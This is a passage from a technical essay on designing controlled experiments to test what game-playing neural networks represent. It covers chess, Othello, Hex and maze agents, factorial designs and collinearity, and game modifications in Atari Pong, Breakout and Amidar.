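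Sandmann and colleagues preferred to study the network people actually use. They focused on "forgotten" puzzles, where the winning move is the top choice in one of Leela's middle layers but not in its final output. They downloaded the game each puzzle came from to recover its real history. For the edited version, they changed the current board and left the seven earlier boards as they were.

This makes the input slightly unnatural, because no legal move leads from the last of those boards to the edited one. In addition to the intended change, Leela might respond to the sudden appearance of a pawn or the jump of a knight across the board. To check, they repeated the generation of edits and the patching in two other ways:

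| Input for the edited position | What differs from the unedited input | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Edited board with the real earlier boards | One board | No legal move connects the last two boards |
| Edited board repeated in all eight places | All eight boards | Neither position has its real history |
| Edited board alone, with the adjusted network | One board | The network is not quite the one people use |

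All three methods gave the same qualitative results, with the follow-up's landing square standing out in the middle and later layers. Each method has a different flaw, so no single flaw is likely to explain the pattern. The exact size of the effects may still depend on the method.

Sandmann and colleagues also had to change the limits. In a forgotten puzzle, Leela may already give the winning move a probability well under 10%, so requiring a probability below 10% would accept almost any edit. They instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1.0. They kept the limit of 0.2 for the weak network's log odds and added a limit on the overall change in its move probabilities (a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.2).

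Their rule about value is also stricter. The original rule excluded only edits that raised Leela's value by more than 0.1, whereas theirs required the value to fall by more than 0.1, so every edit they used made the position worse for the player by Leela's estimate. This makes sense when the aim is to spoil a winning move, but it means that the value always falls as well. An activation that recorded only how well the player was doing would therefore also differ between the two boards.

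These rules produced a usable edit for 7,460 of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, or 86.3%. For the 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved, they kept the original 10% rule and got a usable edit for 87.6%. They then removed puzzles where one square had two roles, for instance because the edit had changed the square where the follow-up would land. That left 5,597 forgotten and 12,080 solved puzzles, so nearly half of the solved ones were excluded overall.

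They also used random squares as a control in each forgotten puzzle. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the follow-up's landing square did more harm than 95% of the patches they applied to randomly chosen squares. About 5% of puzzles would pass if that square were no different from the rest, but 85.9% did. The share of puzzles that pass is more informative than the average effect, because a minority of puzzles with very large effects could produce a high average.

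### A second legal move as the control

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. OthelloGPT is a network that researchers trained to predict the next move from the list of moves so far. That list is its only input, so an experimenter can't use the input to add or remove a single disc. They have to change a move instead, and every legal move changes at least two squares.

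In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) tested whether OthelloGPT's activations keep track of a disc's colour when a move flips it. They chose moves that flip exactly one disc, so that the board changes only on the new disc's square and the flipped disc's square. As a control, they chose another legal move from the same position that did not flip that disc. In one of their games, White can play d7, which flips the black disc on c6, or g1, which does not.

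The two versions share every earlier move, the move number and the player whose turn comes next. The last of these is essential because of how the probe works. Cao and colleagues trained it to report whether each square is empty, belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or belongs to the other player ("theirs"). On games they had kept out of its training, it was right about 99.2% of the time. But these labels depend on whose turn it is, and every move changes the turn:

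| Moment | Player about to move | Owner of the disc on c6 | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before White's move | White | Black | Theirs |
| After d7 (flips the disc) | Black | White | Theirs |
| After g1 (control) | Black | Black | Mine |

The flipped disc on c6 keeps its label, while every other disc already on the board switches between "mine" and "theirs". A researcher who compared only the positions before and after d7 would see that the label on c6 had stayed the same and might conclude that the network had missed the flip. Comparing d7 with g1 avoids this mistake, because it is Black's turn after either move.

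Cao and colleagues also required that neither the control's new disc nor any disc it flipped lie on the eight lines running out from the disc in question. Of 4,000 events, 3,194 had a control that met this rule. They used 1,000 of these events, taking 40 from each move number from 10 to 34, because move number was the unwanted factor with the most influence. The probe's readings for the disc after the flipping move and after the control differed by an average of 13.98 logits, the raw scores that the probe converts into probabilities (95% interval 13.86 to 14.10).

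The control move differs in more than leaving the disc alone, which is the only difference they describe. Every legal move in Othello flips at least one disc, so the control must flip one or more discs elsewhere. The strict rule also changes where the new disc can land. A move that flips only the disc in question has to land right beside it, because a flipped disc must lie directly between the new disc and another of the same colour. The strict rule bars the control from those neighbouring squares, since they are all on the eight forbidden lines.

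So every test move lands next to the disc in question, and no control move does. A network that treated every neighbour of a new disc as flipped would show a similar gap between tests and controls. The probe's accuracy makes this very unlikely, since such a network would soon represent the board incorrectly. Still, a control move that landed next to the disc without trapping it would rule this out directly, and a looser version of their selection rule would allow one.

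In another experiment, they compared legal moves with illegal ones and included two legal controls for each game. Any two moves differ in many ways, so a probe might separate them for reasons unrelated to legality. The second control let them check how often this happens by comparing one legal move with another. A probe for legality ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 94% of the time on held-out games. When they compared the two legal controls, the figure was 49%, with an interval from 46% to 51%, which is consistent with chance.

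To keep everything else the same, the experimenters changed one move and left the others alone. The later moves had been played on the original board, so they no longer matched the position, much as the recorded moves of a chess game don't lead to an edited position. The experimenters therefore did not treat the scores of those later moves as judgements of legality. They also ran a version where OthelloGPT continued each game itself. The later moves then followed from the changed move, but the games differed in many moves instead of one.

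### Positions built for the test

An experimenter can also build a position from scratch so that only an agent that uses the concept should succeed. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) did this for the board game Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, using an agent trained with AlphaZero's method.

Hex players take turns filling six-sided cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two edges of the board. A basic concept is the *bridge*, two pieces of one colour with a pair of empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of those cells, the player can fill the other, so the opponent can't separate the pieces.

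To test this concept, their program placed a bridge at a random position on a nine-by-nine board and connected it to the player's two edges. It then gave the opponent a nearly complete chain leading to the same spot and added the fewest random pieces needed to make the position valid. When the opponent plays in one cell of the bridge, the agent wins if it responds in the other and loses otherwise. The program built 100 positions like this for each of seven concepts that help a player connect pieces.

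Lovering and colleagues made the positions so extreme because their agent's training had rewarded slow wins as much as fast ones. In one position with an easy win, the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent like this could recognise a bridge and still play elsewhere, because it would win later anyway. When they left out the opponent's threatening chain, the agent did pass less often, which they attribute to its taking longer routes to victory.

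By the end of training, the agent could use all seven concepts to win. But Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that, as a side effect of the forced positions, the opponent is about to complete a chain in every test, so an agent could pass by following a general rule to block it. They reply that the agent's scores differed somewhat between concepts, and that the agent would still have to use the particular concept to block.

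The reply is only partly convincing for the bridge. Once the opponent has played into one cell, the other cell both completes the agent's chain and stops the opponent's. The rules link these two effects, because Hex can't end in a draw and one player's finished chain always blocks the other's. An agent that checked whether the opponent could win on the next move, and filled that cell, would pass the test without recognising bridges. Different scores for different concepts don't rule this out, since some threats may be harder to spot than others. It would help to also test the agent on positions with the same kind of threat but no bridge, to see how well it blocks in general.

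They controlled their probes differently, generating 2,500 boards for each concept, some with the pattern and some without. To make a board without it, they moved the pattern's pieces to random places, which kept the number of pieces the same. They also trained a second probe on scrambled boards, where a fixed scheme moved every cell to a new location. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original but no meaningful Hex patterns. They subtracted the second probe's accuracy from the first's to test whether the network makes a pattern easier to read when it means something in the game. The difference can't show which pattern, because scrambling destroys bridges, chains and every other arrangement of neighbouring cells at once.

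Two further concepts concern cells that a player should leave empty. A *dead* cell can't affect the result whoever fills it, and a *captured* cell effectively belongs to one player already. The agent passed a test if it avoided such cells for the rest of a game against itself, and it failed 25% of the tests. This may be weak evidence of whether it recognises them, because a wasted move wasn't guaranteed to lose the game, and the agent had no reason to avoid one if it was going to win anyway. A fairer test would follow the same principle as the tests for bridges and use a position so close that a single wasted move loses.

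## Can several edits separate what one edit cannot?

In the five-piece chess position from section 1, moving White's pawn from a2 to b2 lets White's rook attack Black's queen on a8. It also gives the rook seven more moves. The attack always comes with those extra moves, but an experimenter can add the moves without the attack by putting the queen on another file before moving the pawn. If the network responds much more strongly to the pawn move when the queen is on a8, the seven extra moves are probably not the reason.

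### Four positions instead of two

The comparison needs four positions, one for each combination of pawn square (a2 or b2) and queen square (a8 or c8). White's king stays on g1 and White's rook on a1, Black's king stays on g8, and it is always White's move. An experiment that tests every combination of two or more separate changes has a *factorial design*, and this one is the smallest kind, a two-by-two.

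Moving the pawn raises White's legal moves from 10 to 17 with the queen on a8, and from 12 to 19 with the queen on c8. The increase is seven both times, and all of it comes from the rook.

Let V be the network's value for White. The experimenter measures the effect of the pawn move with each placement of the queen, then subtracts:

[V(b2, a8) − V(a2, a8)] − [V(b2, c8) − V(a2, c8)].

Statisticians call this difference between differences the *interaction* of the two changes. The experimenter can do the same subtraction on the derived quantities, to see which side effects cancel. The table gives the change that the pawn move makes with the queen on a8, on c8 and on a third square, e6:

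| Derived quantity | Queen on a8 | Queen on c8 | a8 minus c8 | Queen on e6 | a8 minus e6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook attacks queen | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Rook's moves | +7 | +7 | 0 | +7 | 0 |
| White's legal moves | +7 | +7 | 0 | +7 | 0 |
| Rook protects pawn | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Queen attacks rook | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Queen attacks pawn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| White can give check | +1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
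| Queen's moves, if it were Black's turn | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |

The design with c8 removes the rook's moves and White's legal moves, which neither pawn edit in section 1 could do. Four side effects remain. The queen attacks the rook, it no longer attacks the pawn, it has one more move, and White can give check by capturing on a8. (With the queen on c8, the rook can also reach a8, but the queen stands between it and Black's king.)

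Using e6 as the comparison square removes two of these four. From e6 the queen attacks the pawn on a2 along a diagonal, so it stops attacking the pawn when the pawn moves, as it does from a8. A queen on e6 also leaves the eighth rank clear, so the rook can give check on a8 once the file is open. Which second queen square is used therefore matters about as much as whether one is used at all.

No comparison square can cancel the queen's attack on the rook, because moving the pawn off a2 can expose the rook to the queen only along the a-file, where the two pieces always attack each other.

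Protein chemists use the same subtraction to test whether two parts of a molecule affect each other. They measure a protein in its normal form, with each of two mutations separately, and with both. *Double Mutant Cycles as a Tool to Address Folding, Binding, and Allostery* dates the idea that one amino acid's role can depend on another to about 1984, two years after the first protein with a deliberately chosen mutation was made. *Probing the role of an invariant active site His* applies the method to an enzyme and the sugar it acts on, changing one group on each. If the two groups don't interact, each change has the same effect on the energy whether or not the other change has been made. Any difference between those effects measures how strongly the groups interact.

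The chess experimenter is also looking for an interaction. A threat to the queen depends on the positions of both the pawn and the queen, so a network that detects threats should respond to the two changes together in a way that can't be predicted from its responses to each change alone.

### Solving for the effects

A change table with several edits also makes it possible to estimate several effects at once, provided that they add up. Let yᵢ be the bundled effect of edit i, let xᵢⱼ be the change it makes in quantity j, and let βⱼ be the network's response to a change of one unit in that quantity. Then

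yᵢ = xᵢ₁β₁ + xᵢ₂β₂ + … + xᵢₖβₖ.

The experimenter calculates the x's from the rules, measures the y's, and solves for the β's. Here are three edits with invented responses:

| Edit | Rook attacks queen | Rook's moves | White's material | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the pawn on a2, queen on a8 | +1 | +7 | −1 | +0.50 |
| Move the pawn to b2, queen on a8 | +1 | +7 | 0 | +0.62 |
| Move the pawn to b2, queen on c8 | 0 | +7 | 0 | +0.07 |

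With the queen on c8, the edit changes only the rook's moves, so the response of 0.07 works out to 0.07 / 7 = 0.01 for each extra move. Subtracting 0.07 from the response of 0.62 with the queen on a8 gives the effect of the attack, 0.55. The two edits with the queen on a8 differ only by a point of material, so that point is worth 0.62 − 0.50 = 0.12, and this imaginary network responds mainly to the attack.

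The middle calculation is the two-by-two subtraction again. In general, isolating the target means finding a weight for each edit so that the weighted changes add up to 1 for the target and 0 for every rival. Here the weights are 0, +1 and −1. Such weights exist exactly when the target's column is not a *linear combination* of the other columns (a sum of fixed multiples of them).

To see why the method fails otherwise, suppose the target's column equals a₂ times the second column plus a₃ times the third. Adding any amount t to the target's effect and subtracting a₂t and a₃t from the second and third effects leaves every predicted response unchanged, so no measurement on these edits can determine t. In statistics, the target's effect is then said to be not *identifiable*.

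*Gauss-Markov Theory*, a chapter of statistics notes, states the general rule that all the effects are identifiable only if no column is a combination of the others. When some column is, certain sums of effects may still be identifiable, namely those that equal weighted sums of the average responses.

The target's effect can therefore be estimated even when the rivals' effects cannot be separated from each other. Suppose the experimenter adds a column for White's total legal moves, which change by +5, +7 and +7. This column equals the rook's moves plus twice the material. The first edit gives 7 − 2 = 5, because a deleted pawn takes its two moves with it. SAS's *The Four Types of Estimable Functions* works through a similar case, in which one column equals twice a second plus three times a third. The effects of those three columns are no longer separately identifiable, but the effect of the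 column outside the dependence still is. In the chess table, the estimate of 0.55 for the attack is likewise unchanged. But the 0.01 is now the effect of a rook move plus the effect of a legal move, and the three responses cannot be used to separate the two.

Each additional rival with an independent column requires another edit, so three edits can separate the target from at most two such rivals. McGrath and colleagues listed 209 chess functions for AlphaZero. If no function's column were a combination of the others, separating one function from the rest would take at least 209 edits.

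When there are more edits than unknown effects, usually no set of effects matches every response exactly. The standard solution, *least squares*, picks the effects that minimise the total squared error. In most of statistics that error is random, and repeating the measurement averages it away. A network that always gives the same value for the same board has no such noise, so the error must come from quantities missing from the table or from effects that don't add, and repeating an edit doesn't reduce it.

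### Adding the attack on the rook

The calculation above left out "queen attacks rook", a confound that the rules make unavoidable. It changes by +1, +1 and 0 in the three edits, exactly like the target, so the responses determine only the sum of the two effects, which is 0.55. The attack on the queen may contribute 0.55 and the attack on the rook nothing, or the reverse, or they may contribute +0.58 and −0.03 respectively. More edits of the same kind would not separate the two effects, because the two columns would also agree in the new rows.

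The experimenter needs an edit that changes the two quantities by different amounts. Suppose Black's queen starts on f6, where it attacks the rook on a1 along the diagonal. Moving the pawn from a2 to b2 now blocks that attack and still opens the a-file:

| Edit | Rook attacks queen | Queen attacks rook | Rook's moves | White's material | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the pawn to b2, queen on f6 | 0 | −1 | +7 | 0 | +0.10 |

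Seven rook moves account for 0.07 of this invented response. The remaining 0.03 is what White gains when the attack on its rook ends, so an attack on the rook is worth −0.03 and the attack on the queen is worth 0.55 + 0.03 = 0.58.

This answer depends on a stronger assumption than the earlier ones, namely that losing an attack along a diagonal has exactly the opposite effect to gaining one along a file, even though White can answer the attack along the file by capturing the queen. The new edit also lets the queen attack the pawn on b2, so a cautious experimenter would add a column for that attack and find another edit to go with it.

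### When the effects don't add

This arithmetic assumes that a unit of each quantity has the same effect in every position. If a rook move has a larger effect in some positions than in others, the estimated effect of the target can include that difference.

Suppose each extra rook move adds 0.03 to the response with the queen on a8 but 0.01 with the queen on c8, perhaps because an active rook matters more when it faces the queen's side. With the queen on a8, seven moves then account for 0.21 of the response, and the attack accounts for 0.62 − 0.21 = 0.41. This explanation fits all three original responses as well as the first one does. Adding a column for "extra rook moves while the queen is on a8" doesn't help, because its entries are 7, 7 and 0, exactly seven times the target's column.

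An edit that gives the rook more moves without opening the file can separate the two accounts. Moving White's king from g1 to h2 with the queen on a8, as in section 2, adds two moves for the rook and none for the other pieces. If the king's new square has no effect of its own, the first account predicts a rise of 0.02 and the second a rise of 0.06.

A spare edit can also test whether the effects add. Deleting the pawn while the queen is on c8 gives the rook seven moves and lowers White's material by a point, so adding the three effects predicts a change of 0.07 − 0.12 = −0.05. If the network's value rises, either something is missing from the table or the effects don't add. A table with as many effects as edits will fit any responses perfectly, so a perfect fit isn't evidence that the model is right.

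The scale of the output can also create an interaction. A network that ignores threats might add 1 to White's log odds of winning when the pawn moves, wherever the queen is. If White starts with even chances when the queen is on a8, its probability rises from 50% to 73%. If it starts at log odds of −3 when the queen is on c8, its probability rises from about 5% to 12%. The two-by-two subtraction then gives a apparent threat effect of 16 percentage points, although the same subtraction on the log-odds scale gives 0.

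Converting probabilities to log odds is therefore sensible, but it removes the problem only if the network's effects add on that scale. If moving the pawn raised White's value with the queen on a8 and lowered it with the queen on c8, no rescaling that keeps the values in order could make the two effects equal. This pattern, called a *cross-over interaction*, would show that the network combines the positions of the pawn and the queen somehow, but it could do that without representing the threat.

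Henson, in *A comment on Sternberg (2011)*, is more pessimistic about a related question, whether such patterns in psychological and brain data can show that more than one mental process is involved. He argues that if the measurement and the processes may both be nonlinear, even a cross-over interaction doesn't settle the matter, and neither does finding that the effects of two factors add up. For games, this is a reason to treat the two-by-two result as evidence against particular rival explanations, such as a fixed bonus for rook moves, and to be wary of inferring the network's inner organisation from it.

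### How well effects add in one kind of maze agent

Whether effects add is partly an empirical question. Brown and Young (2026) give some idea of the answer in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained 298 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Going to red things and going to crosses earn the same reward in that training, so we can't tell from the training alone which the agent has learned to do.

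Colour and shape are easy to separate because no rule of the maze connects them. Brown and Young crossed four colours with six shapes to get 24 objects. They tested each agent on all 276 possible pairs of objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and recorded which object the agent reached first, if any. The objects and the agent started in random places, so differences in path length should largely average out. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects.

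They then compared two ways of describing each agent's choices. One gives every object its own value. The other gives a value to each colour and each shape, and adds the two. They scored the descriptions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from the agents' actual choices, where 0 is a perfect match:

| Description of the agent's preferences | Values per agent | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |
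| Colour value plus shape value | 10 | 0.1247 |
| Separate value for each object | 24 | 0.0921 |

Adding a value for colour to a value for shape achieves about 88% of the improvement that a separate value for each combination does. The remaining gap probably overstates the interactions, since 24 adjustable numbers will always fit the same data at least as well as 10. So additivity is a good approximation for these agents, but not exact.

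Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences from an agent's training history alone. When they let pairs of features interact, the divergence fell from 0.1765 to 0.1605. It fell further, to 0.1513, when they dropped the interactions and instead let training on one feature change the value of another. Some of the apparent interaction may therefore come from how the agent learned its preferences.

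Even here the features weren't perfectly separate. Black was the colour the agents learned to value least, and the maze walls were also black. Painting an object black therefore also makes it look more like a wall, and the design can't separate the two effects because it has no condition with walls of another colour. Effects also add more easily when the features are a colour and a shape than when they are an attack and the moves that come with it, so the 88% might not hold for chess.

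### Ten thousand runs through random mazes

Experimenters often have a large collection of random states instead of a few chosen edits. Mini and colleagues used such a collection to study the mouse from section 1, which had always found its cheese near the top-right corner in training. They wanted to know what determines whether the mouse goes to the cheese or the corner when the cheese is elsewhere.

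They let the mouse run once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded any maze where the routes to the cheese and the corner never split, because the mouse makes no choice there. (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls mazes where following one goal also satisfies the other "non-distinguishing".) They also discarded mazes with the cheese in the five-by-five corner region where it had been in training. That left the 5,239 mazes from section 1.

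For each one they calculated eleven quantities. Ten were distances between five pairs of landmarks, with each pair measured both in steps and in a straight line. The pairs were the cheese and the decision square, and each of these with the corner square and the corner region. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left of the grid. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, and six of the eleven quantities predicted the outcome better than that when used alone. All six were distances from the cheese, and the mouse was less likely to reach it when they were longer.

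A regression on all six together was right 84.1% of the time, but its coefficients are hard to interpret:

| Distance from the cheese | Variance inflation factor | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| To the corner square, straight line | 107.96 | −2.522 |
| To the corner region, straight line | 107.52 | +0.282 |
| To the corner square, steps | 7.88 | +1.142 |
| To the corner region, steps | 8.01 | −0.003 |
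| To the decision square, steps | 5.43 | −1.200 |
| To the decision square, straight line | 5.16 | −0.523 |

(The paper prints the last coefficient without a minus sign. This is apparently a misprint, since its text counts this distance among those whose sign never changed.)

The *variance inflation factor* measures how close a column comes to being a combination of the others. If R² is the share of a column's variation that the other columns can predict, the factor is

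1 / (1 − R²).

The variance inflation factor is 1 for a column unrelated to the others and infinite for a column that is an exact combination of them. Statisticians commonly worry when it is above 4. A factor of 108 means the experimenter needs about 108 times as many mazes to estimate the effect as precisely as if the column were unrelated to the others. The two columns with factors near 108 are the straight-line distances to the corner square and to the region around it, which are almost the same.

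Dependence of this kind does little harm to prediction. *Gauss-Markov Theory* shows that when the dependence is exact, all the sets of coefficients that fit best make the same predictions. So accurate predictions are no reason to trust the individual coefficients.

Two of the six distances have positive coefficients here although they had negative ones on their own. This *sign flip* is a common symptom of related columns, and Mini and colleagues took it as a reason not to interpret them. A rule of the mazes suggests a more interesting explanation for one of them. Because the mazes have no loops, the route from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square, so

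steps from cheese to corner = steps from cheese to decision square + steps from decision square to corner.

If the regression holds the steps from the cheese to the decision square fixed, a longer route from the cheese to the corner must include a longer walk from the decision square to the corner. A mouse that compared the two walks would then be more likely to choose the cheese, which fits the +1.142. The sign flip may therefore be meaningful, but this is only a possible reading, because the walk from the decision square to the corner predicted nothing useful on its own. The equation also means that no edit can change one of these three step counts while holding the other two fixed.

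### Three distances and a second batch

Mini and colleagues kept the three distances whose signs stayed the same across 2,000 random train/test splits. These were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. With only these three, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

The distance from the cheese to the corner has a variance inflation factor of just 1.05 in this smaller set, so the regression can easily separate its effect from the others. Dropping it lowers accuracy to 75.9%. The other two have factors of about 4.65, which follow from their correlation of 0.886. Dropping either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, as section 1 described, but dropping both lowers it by about five points. The pair clearly carries useful information, but it is hard to tell from the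 regression which of the two supplies it.

More data made this harder. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, most of the findings held, but dropping the straight line from the decision square to the cheese cost no accuracy at all. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on thirteen networks trained with corner regions of different sizes, using about 550 mazes for each:

| Distance | Negative coefficient | Zero | Positive |
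|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 9 | 3 | 1 |

The uncertain variable, straight-line distance, is also the most interesting one. An agent that prefers earlier rewards to later ones should care how many steps away the cheese is, not how near it looks across a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude from the straight-line effect that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it, although they are more cautious about the same effect in their detailed analysis. The caution seems right, because even a coefficient with a perfectly stable sign may reflect the effect of a different variable. For example, if the mouse's response to the number of steps were nonlinear, a linear regression could assign part of that response to straight-line distance.

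The outcome measure adds another confound for step distance. The mouse samples each move from the network's probabilities, so a longer route gives it more chances to go wrong. If it took the right step 98% of the time and never recovered from a mistake, it would finish a five-step route 90% of the time and a twenty-step route 67% of the time, even though its tendency to head for the cheese was the same on both.

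### Longer routes with the same straight lines

The team also edited mazes by hand, which deals with both problems for step distance. They lengthened the route from the decision square to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance. They measured the probability of the mouse's first move towards the cheese, so the number of later chances to go wrong didn't matter. The longer route reliably made that first move less likely, as in the pair of mazes from section 1.

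For example, suppose a three-by-three maze has walls on (2,2) and (2,3), with a mouse on (1,1) and cheese on (3,1). The mouse can reach the cheese in two steps through (2,1). If the wall on (2,3) is moved to (2,1), the mouse has to go up the left side, across the top and down the right side, which takes six steps. The mouse and the cheese start in the same places, the number of walls is the same, and the maze still has no loops.

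This edit consists of two changes, so a two-by-two design seems natural, but the rules spoil it:

| | (2,3) stays closed | (2,3) opens |
|---|---|---|
| (2,1) stays open | 2 steps | 2 steps, with a loop |
| (2,1) closes | No route | 6 steps |

One of the four mazes has no path length, and another has a loop, which the mouse never met in training. So the experimenter can't subtract the separate effects of the two wall changes as they could with the pawn and the queen. A better control is another pair of wall changes, one opening and one closing, that leaves the route to the cheese unchanged. In a larger maze, the experimenter can also make both changes far from the decision square, so that the first step towards the cheese stays the same.

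The hand edits are stronger evidence about step distance than the regression, because they remove straight-line distance as an explanation instead of estimating how much it contributes. But they are informal. The team describes extensive experience with such edits but gives no count or average effect, and doesn't make clear how it chose which mazes to edit or whether it tried control edits.

Edits to the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese were harder to make, and their results were suggestive but difficult to interpret. Much of the difficulty is geometric. To change this distance while keeping the decision square, the experimenter has to move the cheese. That usually changes the cheese's distance from the corner too, which has a strong effect of its own. The number of steps also has to stay the same, but each step changes either the column or the row by one,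 so moving the cheese to a neighbouring square always changes whether the number of steps is even or odd.

Suitable squares exist. Suppose the corner is at (10,10), the decision square at (2,4) and the cheese at (4,8). Moving the cheese to (8,4), its mirror image across the diagonal through the corner, keeps it 6.3 squares from the corner. Its straight-line distance from the decision square rises from 4.5 to 6, while the route can be ten steps long both before and after the move. But the experimenter has to build a corridor to the new square, and every wall they move changes the image the network receives.

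## What is gained and lost by breaking the rule that ties two quantities together?

When no legal edit separates two quantities, an experimenter can still separate them by changing the rules in the game's code. This section calls such a change a *rule-breaking edit*. It puts the agent in states that the original game would never, or hardly ever, produce.

A rule-breaking edit only helps if the agent's input shows the difference. Suppose a programmer changes chess so that queens can't capture along files. White's rook on a1 could then attack Black's queen on a8 without the queen attacking it back. But a network like Leela receives the pieces and their squares, not a list of attacks, so its input and output would be the same as before. A new network trained on the altered game might respond differently, but it wouldn't be the network under study. The method suits games where the input shows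 both linked quantities, as a screen does with two moving objects.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In the Atari version of Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth across the screen. The agent moves the right paddle up and down, and the game's program moves the left one. A side scores a point when the ball gets past the other's paddle, and the first to 21 points wins. The agent's score is its own points minus the opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21.

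The program moves the opponent's paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the paddle and ball every tenth frame. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996. By the formula in section 5, this gives a variance inflation factor of about 125, higher than the 108 for the mouse's distances.

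An agent could play well by copying the opponent. If the ball's height were spread evenly over its range of 156 pixels, an estimate of that height based on the opponent's paddle would typically be off by about 4 pixels, which is small compared with the agent's 16-pixel-tall paddle. The opponent's paddle may also be easier to follow than the ball, which flickers.

Delfosse and colleagues discovered this shortcut in an agent whose decisions they could read. The agent took a list of the objects on the screen, calculated relations between them, such as distances, and chose a move with a decision tree. In Pong, the tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

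Ordinary networks have no such tree to read, so researchers often examine them with *importance maps*, also called saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the output. For networks trained on Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. They show that the opponent's paddle affects the output, but not how the agent uses it. The agent may be aiming the ball past the paddle, as the maps seem to suggest, or using the paddle to find the ball.

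To find out, they changed the game in two ways:

| Change | Does the opponent's paddle show the height of an approaching ball? | What else is new to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the opponent, which keeps playing as before | No | One of the three moving objects is missing |
| Freeze the opponent after it returns the ball, until the agent hits it back | No | The opponent stands still, often far from the ball's height |

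Hiding the opponent reduced both the ordinary networks and the agents with decision trees to the level of random play. Freezing the opponent also left agents unable to return the ball reliably.

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the researchers make such changes by overwriting the console's memory while the game runs. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) explain in *HackAtari* that the memory holds the height of the opponent's paddle in two cells, 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but the game ignores a new value in cell 50 and soon replaces it. After a single change to cell 21, the opponent would start following the ball again, so their software has to restore the old height at every step while the ball travels towards the agent.

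The collection now has more than 224 variations of 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used it to test six agents, each trained with a different algorithm on the original games only. To compare games with different scoring, they subtract the score of random play from each result and express the change as a share of the original lead over random play. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 in both versions. Applying their formula to the published scores gives the last column:

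| Player | Ordinary Pong | Frozen opponent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| Humans | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

Five of the six agents went from winning to losing heavily. IMPALA's score fell by only three points, and the uncertainty ranges of its two scores overlap.

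### Changing a game to test an importance map

Several years earlier, in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) had used changes to games to check what people infer from importance maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used maps as evidence, and only three came with any further experiment. In one of the 46 claims, Greydanus and colleagues (2017) said that a Pong agent had overfitted to its particular opponent. They also reported in that paper that their agent attended to very little besides its own paddle, whereas the later maps highlighted all three moving objects.

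Many importance maps come from blurring or masking parts of the picture, which produces images that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a set of rebuilt Atari games in which an experimenter can set any part of the state and let the game draw the picture as usual. They trained agents on two games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks. Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and the player has to cover a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. They watched the maps during play, wrote down three claims that the maps suggested, and tested each one:

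| Claim suggested by the maps | Change to the game | What the change separates |
|---|---|---|
| The Breakout agent recognises a tunnel through the bricks and aims at it | Shift or mirror the bricks, sometimes with the ball and paddle | The tunnel from its place on the screen |
| The Amidar agent uses the displayed score to guide its route | Display a false score | The displayed score from progress in the game |
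| The Amidar agent recognises nearby enemies and avoids them | Move enemies closer or farther away | An enemy's distance from whatever usually comes with it |

Of these changes, the false score most clearly breaks a rule, because the game normally calculates the score from what the player has done. A mirrored wall of bricks, by contrast, could arise in ordinary play.

The highlighted area on the Breakout map did not reliably move with the tunnel, as it should have if the map showed that the agent recognised tunnels. The tunnel's importance on the map depended heavily on its position, decreasing when the bricks moved left and increasing when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

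For Amidar's score, they tried four kinds of false display:

- resetting the score to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one number for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down

All four false scores changed how much reward the agent earned over 1,000 steps, usually because it died early. The paper singles out the two that jumped about as harmful. Yet the score remained about as important on the maps as in ordinary games. For one type of map, the correlation between changes in reward and changes in the score's importance ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. The paper's text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but its table shows the reverse. The maps therefore gave little indication of which false scores would harm the agent.

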